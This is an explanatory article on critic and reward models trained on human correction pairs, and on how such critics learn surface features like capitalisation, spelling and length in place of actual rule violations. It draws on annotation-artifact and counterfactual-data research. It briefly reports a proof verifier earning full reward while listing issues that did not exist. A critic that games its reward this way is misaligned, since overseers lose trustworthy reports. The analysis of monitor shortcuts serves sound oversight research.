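# How critics trained on human corrections learn surface features instead of rule violations

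## Critics, correction pairs and surface features

A critic is a model that reads a text and reports problems in it, as a score, a label or written comments. Companies that build or deploy language models use critics because people cannot read everything these models write. One convenient source of training data for critics is the editing that people do anyway, in which a reviewer rejects a draft, notes which rule it broke and writes a better version. The rejected draft and the reviewer's corrected version form a correction pair.

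Someone who corrects a text that was rejected for breaking a stated rule often also tidies its spelling, tone and layout. These edits have nothing to do with the rule, but they distinguish corrected texts from rejected ones just as the repair does. A critic trained on such correction pairs may therefore do well in training by learning to tell tidy texts from untidy ones, without learning the rule at all. The classic measurements of this kind of fault date from 2018 and come from a different task, natural language inference, so applying them to correction pairs is an extrapolation.

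### Three forms of critic

The simplest critic is a classifier, which returns a label. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard model, a classifier that checks conversations against rules its user has written. Its labelling prompt takes one rule and one transcript and requires a label of VIOLATED or NOT VIOLATED, with an explanation that quotes the rule or the transcript where possible. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, give the model a whole policy of up to 100 rules and a record of a software agent's actions, and the model returns an analysis and the identifiers of the broken rules. Operators mostly use classifiers like these to decide what to block or log, acting on whatever the classifiers flag.

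A scorer gives text a number, higher for better text. It is usually called a reward model because it is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes several replies, the scorer grades them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scorers can also pick the best of several finished replies. The score comes without reasons, so if the scorer has learned the wrong thing, a human reader has no explanation in which to spot the mistake.

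The third form writes comments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. Human graders who saw the comments found about 50% more flaws than graders who did not. They also distinguished between telling whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether someone else's critique is valid and helpful, and using a critique to rewrite the answer. A model can be good at telling whether an answer has a flaw but poor at describing it.

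Training can also use written comments directly. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. A comment stays in the training set only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

Many current critics mix the forms. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that lists the issues in a mathematical proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, and they used the score as the reward for a proof-writing model. *RRC* (2026) compares a plain scorer with a text-generating reward model trained on the same preference data. The generating model was much better at ranking replies, but using its output as the reward in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains.

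### One record and its labels

In an invented customer service case, the rule is "do not promise a refund before the order has been checked". A support agent drafts "hi, sorry about that!! we will refund you today". A reviewer rejects the draft, cites the rule and writes "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. I will check your order, and if it qualifies we will refund you." The training record holds the cited rule and the two texts, which differ in ten ways.

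| Difference | Rejected text | Corrected text | Concerns the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "hi" | "Hello" | No |
| Capital letters | none | three | No |
| Form of the apology | "sorry" | "I am sorry" | No |
| Object of the apology | "that" | "the delay" | No |
| Mark after the apology | "!!" | full stop | No |
| End of the message | no full stop | full stop | No |
| Speaker | "we" | "I" and "we" | No |
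| Timing | "today" | no date | Partly |
| **Refund** | **promised outright** | **depends on a check of the order** | **Yes** |
| Length | 9 words | 20 words | As a side effect |

Deleting "today" would leave "we will refund you", which still promises the money before anyone has looked at the order, so the word makes the violation worse but is not the violation itself. Nine of the eleven extra words in the correction belong to the new clause about checking the order, which also adds a comma. A reviewer who fixed only the violation would therefore still have produced a longer text, so careful editing alone cannot remove every surface difference from a pair.

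An ordinary correction pair does not mark which words broke the rule, though some other formats do. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) prompts a critic model to keep its edit to a harmful reply "as small as you can", and to put one pair of tags around the violating passage and another around its replacement. Because this critic is a prompted model working on safety violations, its edits are weak evidence of what human correctors do.

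Developers can draw labels from the record in two ways. A pointwise label judges each text alone. The rejected text with the refund rule gets "violated", and the corrected text with the same rule gets "not violated". Developers also need a convention for labeling the other rules in the handbook. *BARRED* (2026), which converts DynaGuard's annotations into labels for single rules, counts a dialogue as non-compliant only with the rules that the annotation names, and as compliant with all the others. This works if the annotator checked every rule. Feng and colleagues list every violated rule for each example, but a busy reviewer who stops at the first violation leaves unchecked rules labeled "compliant".

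A pairwise label records only that the corrected text is better than the rejected one. The usual way to train a scorer on such labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the starting point of *IRPM* (2026). If the scorer gives the corrected text $r_c$ and the rejected text $r_r$, the model sets

$$P(\text{corrected is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and training adjusts the scorer to raise this probability across the whole collection. With scores of 2 and 0.5 the probability is about 0.82. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, and anything that differs between the two texts can widen the gap. After training, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) notes, the scorer grades texts one at a time. Whatever it picked up from comparisons therefore becomes a verdict on a single reply with no counterpart beside it.

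The pointwise scheme includes the cited rule in the input, while the plain pairwise scheme omits it and leaves the reason for the preference implicit. *RewardAnything* (2025) criticises pairwise training for this weakness. Neither scheme's label identifies which of the ten differences mattered.

Critics that write comments also need supervision on the comments themselves, because a critic can reach the correct verdict and still write a bad comment. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their verifier for matching the experts' score, but they saw that it could get full reward on a flawed proof even if the issues it listed didn't exist. They added a second model to check whether the issues were real. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead compares a critique with a fixed list of points it should cover. If the point is that an answer gets a multiplication wrong, calling the answer "less detailed" gets no credit.

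### When a surface feature is a shortcut

A surface feature is a property that a reader can identify without understanding the text, such as length, spelling, formatting or a stock phrase. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A critic takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not itself the violation. For example, a critic that flags every "!!" judges both texts of the refund pair correctly, but it misses the violation in "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. We will refund you today." because that text contains no "!!".

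Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the rule. If the same handbook also banned exclamation marks in replies to complaints, the "!!" would be the violation, and flagging it would be correct. Feng and colleagues build this dependence into their training data. Some of their examples keep an agent's recorded actions fixed and change only the policy, so the correct verdict changes too.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) go further in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in complex language understanding no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every simple correlation is spurious. They also provide a statistical test for finding features that do carry such information. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which is useful for sorting reviews into good and bad but misleading as evidence that a machine understands how people express opinions. This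 position is too strict for rulebooks in general, since some rules simply ban a word or a punctuation mark. But it fits the refund rule well, because no single word in "we will refund you" shows whether somebody has checked the order.

### Nitpicks, hallucinated problems and spurious flags

A flag is a critic's claim that a specific passage has a specific problem. Flags can be wrong in different ways, each of which could occur in the refund case.

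- A nitpick is true but too trivial to matter. On the rejected text, "the greeting should start with a capital letter" is a nitpick.
- A hallucinated problem is a defect that is not there. On the corrected text, "the reply does not apologise" is one, since the reply contains the words "I am sorry".
- A spurious flag names a rule that the text does not break. On the corrected text, "breaks the refund rule: 'we will refund you'" quotes real words and cites a real rule, but the promise depends on a check.

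The kinds can overlap. If the critic flags the corrected text for promising a refund "today" when it contains no such promise, the flag is spurious and the problem is hallucinated. A nitpick also becomes a spurious flag when the critic files it under the wrong rule, for example by labelling a lower-case greeting a violation of the refund rule. One would expect this error from a critic that had learned to detect untidiness instead of violations of the refund rule, because its training gave it only that rule's name as a label for untidiness.

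Papers use terms such as "nitpick" and "spurious" differently. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had raters answer separate questions about nitpicks and "fake problems", and used "spurious" more loosely. Some instructions are meant to exclude trivial flags from the start. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), the prompt for a model that reviews customer-service agents defines a "harmless, recoverable, or cosmetic variation" as a pass.

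### Annotation artifacts and the 2018 results

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The label describes the relation between the two sentences, so a reader who sees only the hypothesis should do little better than chance at guessing it.

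Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on words and two-word sequences from the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection that covers more genres, it reached 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label. In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test using a neural network. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, and 55.5% and 55.2% on MultiNLI's two development sets. The model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets, with the largest relative gains where people had written the hypotheses.

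The crowd workers' habits explain most of this. To contradict a caption quickly, workers wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the person in the photo was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. To stay neutral, they added a purpose, such as earning money for the family, or an adjective that the caption did not support. For entailments, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words, so entailed hypotheses were short. At most seven words or punctuation marks made up 60% of them, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. The instructions probably encouraged these habits. Their sample answers had animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick and pets sitting on a couch, and Gururangan and colleagues trace several of the patterns in SNLI to that example.

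Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning regularities that come from how people produced or labelled the data and that reveal the label. A model that relies on an artifact is using a shortcut. To see whether full models, which read both sentences, did this, they split the test set by whether the one-sentence classifier had succeeded. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the pairs that the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the remaining pairs may be harder for other reasons, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. Gururangan and colleagues also pointed out that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect. The labels in the refund pair are likewise both correct.

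One result from Poliak and colleagues is close to the case of spelling and grammar fixes in correction pairs. Each hypothesis in the FN+ dataset is a sentence with one word swapped for a supposed paraphrase, and bad swaps often made the sentence ungrammatical. In a hand check, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly called entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly called not entailed. Grammaticality was clearly correlated with the label. It is less certain that the model used it, because only 38% of the hypotheses it wrongly called entailed were grammatical, and a model that judged by grammar alone should have made that error mostly on grammatical hypotheses.

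The problem persisted when language models replaced the crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's original instructions to three language models. Classifiers that read only the hypotheses predicted the labels with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

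In SNLI, a hypothesis alone should not reveal its label, but in correction pairs a reply to a customer should, because the premature promise is in the text. The comparable sign of a shortcut in a critic would therefore be high accuracy from capitals, punctuation and length alone, not high accuracy on single texts. The cause of the shortcuts in SNLI, the writers' own habits, probably affects correction pairs too, and more strongly. SNLI's workers wrote hypotheses for all three labels, so a quirk that appeared in all of a worker's sentences was spread across the labels. A corrector writes only the compliant side of each pair, so every habit in the corrector's prose is associated with the label "not violated".

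## What human correctors change besides the violation

In the refund pair, only the clause about checking the order removes the violation. Changes unrelated to the rule, such as the new greeting, are incidental edits. In real data, separating these from the edits that remove a violation requires a unit smaller than the whole correction. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines such a unit, the atomic edit, in a study of clinicians who edit AI-drafted medical notes. An atomic edit is the smallest change to a text with a single intention. Replacing "hi" with "Hello" is one atomic edit, and so is adding the clause about the order together with its comma.

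An auditor can test whether an atomic edit is part of the repair or incidental by restoring the original wording in the corrected text and checking whether the text breaks the cited rule again. Restoring "we will refund you" without the condition breaks the rule, while restoring "hi" does not. This test is a proposal that has not been validated, and it can fail when a reviewer repairs the same fault twice. Suppose the reviewer had written "we may refund you if your order qualifies". Restoring only "will" would leave the condition in place, and deleting only the condition would leave "may", so each edit would look incidental even though together they are the repair. The auditor therefore has to undo neighbouring edits together as well as one at a time.

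### Why correctors change more than the rule requires

Human correctors change more than the violation mostly because nobody asks them for a minimal edit. A reviewer whose correction goes straight to a customer has good reason to fix the greeting too.

Correctors also fix what they notice, which may not be the problem someone else identified. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote feedback on AI answers and a separate group edited the answers to follow it. In the early rounds, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. The researchers suspect that editors had an incentive to overlook problems that would take a lot of rewriting to fix.

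*Disclose with Care* (2026) found the same pattern when people edited their own messages to an interview chatbot. The study offered editing as a privacy control, but without AI suggestions, only 19% of edits reduced the amount of personal information in a message, while 69% left the amount unchanged and 12% increased it. The sample was small, and participants were editing their own words rather than correcting someone else's.

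Correctors also change phrasing to suit their own habits. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited AI text to match their own style removed em dashes and the word "dive", added contractions, and changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". Ordinary corrections probably include fewer of these changes, since the purpose of that task was to match personal style.

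Some incidental edits add facts that the writer of the draft did not know. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a private set of 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one edit that the model's input did not support. Such an edit may be accurate, since the clinician was in the room, but a critic trained on the draft and the edited note cannot tell from the input why the added fact belongs there.

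### Wikipedia's neutrality edits

For the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019, *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*) collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 that editors had justified by Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Under this policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer non-judgemental language. As in a correction pair, the person who made each change also named the rule behind it.

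They then tried to remove every edit that was not a neutrality fix. They dropped revisions that touched more than one sentence, changed fewer than four characters or replaced more than half of the words. They also removed spelling and grammar fixes, new references and links, changes to tables or punctuation, and edits made up mostly of proper nouns. Finally, they matched each old sentence to its new version by word overlap and discarded the pairs with the most unequal lengths. This left 181,496 sentence pairs, in which the average sentence had 28 words and about four of them were revised. They also kept 385,639 neighbouring sentences that the editors had not changed.

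These filters keep or drop each pair as a whole, so they can't remove an incidental edit that shares a sentence with a real fix. In one pair in the corpus, the original sentence is "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." The editor's version is "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity." The violation is "his", which presupposes that programmers are men, and the editor removed it by making the sentence plural. The change from "usually" to "often" has nothing to do with gender, but it passed every filter.

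To check the result, Pryzant and colleagues labelled 500 random pairs by hand and classed 5.6% as noise, meaning that they showed no recognisable bias fix. That figure excludes pairs like the one about programmers, which contain both a fix and an incidental edit, so the share of pairs with some incidental edit is probably higher. In 55,503 pairs the editor changed or deleted only one word, so those pairs can't contain an incidental edit alongside a fix.

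The refund repair made the reply longer, but neutrality repairs tend to shorten the text. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, found that Wikipedia editors remove more words than they add when they neutralize a sentence. No grammar filter will detect this change in length.

The filters also skew the data toward violations that an editor can fix with a few words in one sentence. The one-sentence filter would exclude the refund pair, in which the reviewer changed both the apology and the promise.

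### What professional writers change

For the LAMP corpus (short for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished"), described in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by three language models. The paragraphs were mostly fiction and averaged 205 words. The researchers set no limit on the number of edits and urged the writers to improve the text as they saw fit. The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used a later version with 1,282 pairs to train scorers in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, but the published breakdown of edits covers the original set.

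The writer assigned each edit to one of seven categories, which the researchers had derived from free-form labels in an earlier round. Awkward word choice and phrasing made up 28% of edits, poor sentence structure 20%, unnecessary or redundant exposition 18%, and clichés 17%. The remaining 17% or so covered purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense. Nobody had rejected these paragraphs for breaking a rule, so LAMP is evidence about correctors' habits and not about correction pairs as such. Nearly all of these edits would be incidental under a rule like the refund rule, though the 17% that addressed clichés would count as repairs under a house style that bans them.

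Of the edits, 74% were replacements, 18% were deletions and 8% were insertions. An edit counted as a deletion or an insertion if it only removed or only added text, or if it changed the length by at least 40 characters. About 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept the meaning, according to an automatic similarity score, though Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that their cut-off is fuzzy. If the same proportions held for customer service reviewers, most of the differences between a draft reply and its corrected version would be in wording, not content.

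Some of the wording changes follow a pattern. The word "unspoken" occurred in about 15% of the AI paragraphs, and phrases such as "sense of" and "mix of" were common there but rare or absent in the human-written passages from which the researchers derived the writing tasks. The writers edited 54% of the phrases built like "a mix of pride and". They also edited many ordinary phrases, so the pattern doesn't explain all of that 54%. Still, a critic trained on such pairs could learn to treat "a mix of" as a fault regardless of the rule.

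### Before and after in corrected assistant answers

HelpSteer3 is closer to the everyday work of a chatbot. It contains 14,461 AI answers that people edited in response to written feedback on how helpful each answer was. Wang and colleagues report the average length of the answers before and after editing.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Before (characters) | After (characters) | Mean change | Standard deviation of change |
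|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4,848 | 1,715 | 1,749 | +34 | 758 |
| Science and mathematics | 1,196 | 1,609 | 1,582 | −28 | 694 |
| Code | 3,548 | 2,244 | 3,026 | +782 | 1,191 |
| Languages other than English | 4,869 | 1,141 | 1,050 | −91 | 557 |
| All | 14,461 | 1,643 | 1,813 | +170 | 900 |

The overall increase of 170 characters comes entirely from code answers. Outside code, the average answer became about 28 characters shorter. Code answers grew by 35%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to added comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases. Some of that growth is a response to the feedback, since the instructions encouraged feedback writers to say whether code had enough comments. A critic trained on the whole collection could learn from the code answers to prefer longer answers, and apply that preference to every other kind of answer.

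For 3,274 answers, Wang and colleagues had both an edit that ignored the feedback and a later one that followed it. The edits that ignored feedback shortened the answer by 122 characters on average, while those that followed it lengthened the answer by 33. The researchers think this is because deleting text takes less effort than writing it. They used these pairs to train a model to prefer edits that follow feedback. In the training examples from their main set of edits, they used a language model to remove any feedback that the editor's own summary of changes did not address. This step doesn't remove changes that nobody had asked for.

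Unlike the code annotators, doctors tended to shorten the text they corrected. In *Editing with AI* (2025), they edited 34 of 144 AI-drafted answers to patients, typically cutting them from about 356 characters to 264. One doctor deleted a sentence about drowsiness caused by medication used in surgery. The two studies suggest that whether correction lengthens or shortens a text depends on the material and on what the correctors care about.

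The published HelpSteer3 statistics on surface features cover length but not formatting, spelling or vocabulary. The pairs are public, so anyone could measure those features too.

### Auditing a set of pairs

The procedure below adapts one that Jeong and colleagues used on medical notes. They had a language model extract the atomic edits from each pair and sort them by whether they changed medical content, whether the input supported them, and whether they reflected one clinician's taste. The version here uses a different sorting question for correction pairs and adds the table of directions in steps 4 and 5.

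1. Draw a few hundred pairs at random, with the cited rule and an anonymous code for the corrector.
2. Align the two texts word by word, using any tool that highlights differences between documents, and group the changes into atomic edits.
3. Label each atomic edit as rule-related or incidental, by restoring the original wording and checking the cited rule. Mark edits that merely follow from the repair, such as the plural in the programmer sentence, as rule-related. Have two people label the same subset, to see how often they agree.
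4. Count each surface feature in both texts: length, capitals, exclamation marks, spelling errors, bullet points, greetings, contractions and common phrases. For each pair, record whether the feature rose, fell or stayed the same, and whether a rule-related or an incidental edit moved it.
5. Tabulate the results for the whole sample, then separately by rule, by kind of text and by corrector.

Step 3 is the weak point because a language model can't reliably tell personal taste from general improvement. In a small sample, Jeong and colleagues' model agreed with experts on whether an edit changed medical content in 75% of cases (18 of 24). It agreed with them on whether an edit was personal taste or a general improvement in only 52% (13 of 25), though the experts were unanimous on that question only 64% of the time. A language model can therefore do most of the labelling, but someone should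 check its labels by hand, especially where an edit might be a matter of taste.

A single number then ranks the features. Let $m$ be the share of pairs in which a feature changes, and $d$ the share of those changes that go in the more common direction. Someone who sees both texts and has to guess which is the correction, using only this feature, will be right with probability

$$A = m\,d + \frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + m\left(d - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

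because in the pairs where the feature doesn't change the guess is a coin toss. With invented figures for a customer service department, the table might look like this.

| Surface feature | Pairs in which it changes ($m$) | Changes in the main direction ($d$) | Correct guesses ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 60% | 95% (more) | 77% |
| "Hello" as the greeting | 40% | 100% (added) | 70% |
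| Exclamation marks | 30% | 90% (fewer) | 62% |
| Length | 90% | 60% (longer) | 59% |

Length changes in more pairs than any other feature here, but it is the weakest clue because corrections sometimes make the text longer and sometimes shorter. Literalness in translation is a real example of a feature that changes in both directions. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that 44% of a human post-editor's edits made the translation less literal and 29% made it more literal, which gives $A$ = 58%.

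### Which differences do the most harm

By this reasoning, the worst incidental edits are frequent and nearly always go in the same direction. They are even worse if a model can detect them easily, a factor the formula omits. Changes to capital letters meet all three conditions. A warmer tone may be just as frequent and one-sided, but recognising it takes some understanding of the text.

How easily a feature can be detected matters most for critics that read one text at a time. A feature helps such a critic only if it distinguishes corrected texts in general from rejected ones, not just the two texts in a pair. In HelpSteer3's general answers, the average length rose by 34 characters after editing, but the original answers had a standard deviation of 1,248, so length is almost useless for telling whether a given answer was edited. A greeting that only correctors use is enough by itself to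 identify an edited answer.

A small pool of correctors is risky because each person's habits can affect a large share of the data. Five of LAMP's 18 writers account for 598 of the 1,057 original paragraphs. Some writers mainly replaced text, while others cut far more. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits and the others 6.0 and 6.3. One writer, a magazine editor, told the researchers that "seemed to amplify" is inelegant and "amplified" is better. Based on a matching profile, this writer probably edited 123 of the paragraphs, or 12% of the corpus. If they consistently cut "seemed to", a personal dislike entered the data as a mark of bad text. The effect would be stronger in a company where two or three people write all the corrections, though we can't tell from LAMP how much stronger. An auditor would struggle to spot such a habit by looking at one edit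 at a time, but it should be clear in the table by corrector.

Hiring more correctors reduces the influence of any one person's habits, but not of habits they all share. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions, and the edits that ignored the feedback still shortened answers on average, presumably because deleting is less work for everyone.

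## Why training favours the surface change over the rule

Suppose a company has 1,000 correction pairs for the refund rule. The rejected text contains a misspelling in 300 pairs and the corrected text in only 50, because reviewers fixed most misspellings while correcting the refund promise. Of the 350 misspelt texts, 300 were rejected, so a misspelt text broke the rule with probability 300/350, or 0.857. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a critic can gain from spelling alone.

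A critic that flags every misspelt text and passes everything else correctly labels 300 rejected texts and 950 corrected ones, or 1,250 out of 2,000. Its accuracy is 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it has 86% precision and 30% recall. It doesn't use the refund rule, and it would score the same if the labels referred to a different rule.

### Shared content cancels, habits do not

Pairwise training gives the critic the same opportunity, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Take a simple scorer that measures a list of features in each text, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. With weights $w$, and features $f_c$ for the corrected text and $f_r$ for the rejected one,

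$$\text{gap} = w \cdot f_c - w \cdot f_r = w \cdot (f_c - f_r)$$

A feature with the same value in both texts adds nothing to the gap between their scores. Both versions of a refund reply deal with the same customer, order and complaint, so those details don't affect the gap, but the repair and every incidental edit do. In a neural network, shared content can still change how much a difference affects the gap, but anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out.

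This cancelling is one reason pairs are efficient training data. In a collection of unrelated texts, the variety of topics would partly hide a small habit such as writing "Hello" instead of "hi". Pairing removes that variety, which makes the habit easier to detect.

The weight on such a habit can become large. Suppose the misspelling disappears in 270 of the 1,000 pairs, appears in 20 because the reviewer made a typing error, and stays in 30. If spelling were the scorer's only feature, training would settle where the predicted probability matches the observed share, 270/290 or 0.93. This requires a score gap of ln(270/20), or about 2.6 points per misspelling. If reviewers never introduced a misspelling, there would be no best weight, because every increase would improve the fit on some pairs and worsen it on none. The same applies to a greeting that reviewers add but never remove.

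The repair is an even better clue. It is present in all 1,000 pairs, so a scorer that recognised it would rank every pair correctly. The count therefore shows that spelling is worth learning, but it doesn't yet show that training would favour spelling over the rule.

### More pairs from the same reviewers

In their theoretical analysis, Gardner and colleagues describe how human habits tie a feature to a label. Imagine someone who builds a dataset by drawing examples from a source in which feature $x$ carries no information about label $y$. Whenever the feature turns up with label 0, this person discards the example with probability $r$ and draws another. Half of the examples with the feature have label 1, and all of these survive. The other half have label 0, and only a share $1-r$ of these survive. Among the surviving examples with the feature,

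$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Without any bias ($r=0$) the result is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as $r$ approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of how many known biases affect the data, and do not claim that people build datasets this way.

The approximation is fairly close for corrections. Let $x$ be a misspelling and let label 1 mean "violated". Reviewers cut the number of misspelt texts on the compliant side from 300 to 50, so $r = 5/6$. The formula again gives 1/(2 − 5/6) = 0.857.

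The number of examples does not appear in this formula. If the company collects 10,000 more pairs from the same reviewers, it should expect the same 0.857, only measured more exactly. Gardner and colleagues turn this into a test of whether a feature is tied to a label by more than chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of texts with the feature that carry the label, $p_0$ is the share one would expect if the feature carried no information, and $n$ is the number of texts with the feature. Half of all the texts in the invented collection are rejected ones, so $p_0$ is 0.5, and

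$$z = \frac{0.857 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/350}} \approx 13.4$$

When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, they corrected for testing 28,000 different words, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of roughly 5. Spelling is well above it. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, spelling would have a $z$ of 4.2, below the threshold, although it would be just as misleading. The test also assumes that the 350 texts are independent, but two versions of one reply are not. For correction pairs, it is safer to compare the 270 pairs that lost a misspelling with the 20 that gained one, which gives a $z$ of 14.7.

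Gardner and colleagues also checked whether trained models absorb such correlations. They gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI, and compared its predictions for the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with those for the 50 least tied to it. The model gave the label a higher probability on the strongly tied words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Some of the strongly tied words were ordinary ones such as "there" and "near". The difference was only 2.2 points on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, though they used a different model for it. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

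### When editing removes an artifact

Since correction pairs come from editing, it matters whether editing creates artifacts or removes them. Gardner and colleagues analyse a procedure in which someone takes an example from a biased dataset, changes it a little and labels the result afresh. Two quantities describe the editing. The edit sensitivity $s$ is how often the label changes, given that a certain feature is present in the edited text. The flip rate $e$ is how often the edit adds or removes the feature itself. Proposition 1 states that the feature carries no information about the label in the edited texts if and only if at least one of three conditions holds:

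- $r = 0$, so the original data had no bias to begin with.
- $s = 1/2$, so the label changes half the time. The new label then has no connection with the old one and inherits none of its correlations.
- $e = 1$, so every edit flips the feature. For language, this would mean adding every missing word to every text, which is impossible in practice.

The only practical advice that follows is to aim for an edit sensitivity of one half. The proof assumes that the features, the flip rates and the sensitivities are all independent of one another, and Gardner and colleagues write that no human editing of language can meet this assumption. They treat the proposition as a guideline and advise dataset builders to keep measuring sensitivity and artifacts. They add that editing can introduce bias into unbiased data if the independence assumption fails badly enough. Corrections clearly violate it, because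 a reviewer chooses what to change with a compliant, tidy reply in mind.

Their evidence comes from two sets of edits that researchers had made for an earlier project, one to yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ) and the other to film reviews (IMDb). For the questions, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were tied to one answer, but almost none were after editing. For the reviews, the median was 1.00 because the editors changed the sentiment every time, and the edited reviews contained as many artifacts as the originals. This fits the proposition, but the datasets also differ in task, text length and what the editors were trying to do.

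### The case for flipping every label

One of the best-known proposals for removing shortcuts relies on an edit sensitivity of 1, which looks like the worst possible choice. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers started from 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, and used 1,707 originals and one revision of each for training.

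The two results are compatible because Proposition 1 concerns only the edited texts, while Kaushik and colleagues train on originals and edits together. Suppose "horror" occurs in 60 negative and 40 positive reviews. The editors flip the sentiment and leave the word in place, so it occurs in 60 positive and 40 negative edited reviews. The edited set is as biased as the original, in the opposite direction, and in the combined set the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews.

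The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two kinds of model labelled correctly. The word-count model is a simple linear classifier. BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of general text.

| Training reviews | Word counts, original tests | Word counts, revised tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, revised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
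| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,707 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

When trained only on original reviews, the word-count model did no better than guessing on the revised ones, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. When trained on both kinds, it did well on both, though it scored about one point lower on original reviews than when trained on the same amount of unedited data. Words such as "romantic", "horror" and "script" lost their influence on its predictions. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the models trained on both kinds of review beat those trained on a similar number of originals.

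Another of their experiments shows how well models can predict sentiment from irrelevant text. They trained models on reviews after deleting the passages that the workers had changed, which left only text that would fit either sentiment. Three of the five kinds of model still labelled 58% to 60% of the original test reviews correctly, while BERT scored 49%.

Correction pairs share part of this benefit. Any word the reviewer leaves unchanged appears once with the label "violated" and once with "not violated", so the critic cannot predict the label from the subject of the complaint. The benefit is limited to what reviewers leave unchanged, and it can also make words that matter look uninformative.

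### Relevant features that nobody edits

A text can usually break or satisfy a condition in more than one way. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a photo of a woman standing near two children who are eating. An editor can make the true statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears equally often in true and false statements, so the training data makes the number look as irrelevant as any other unedited word.

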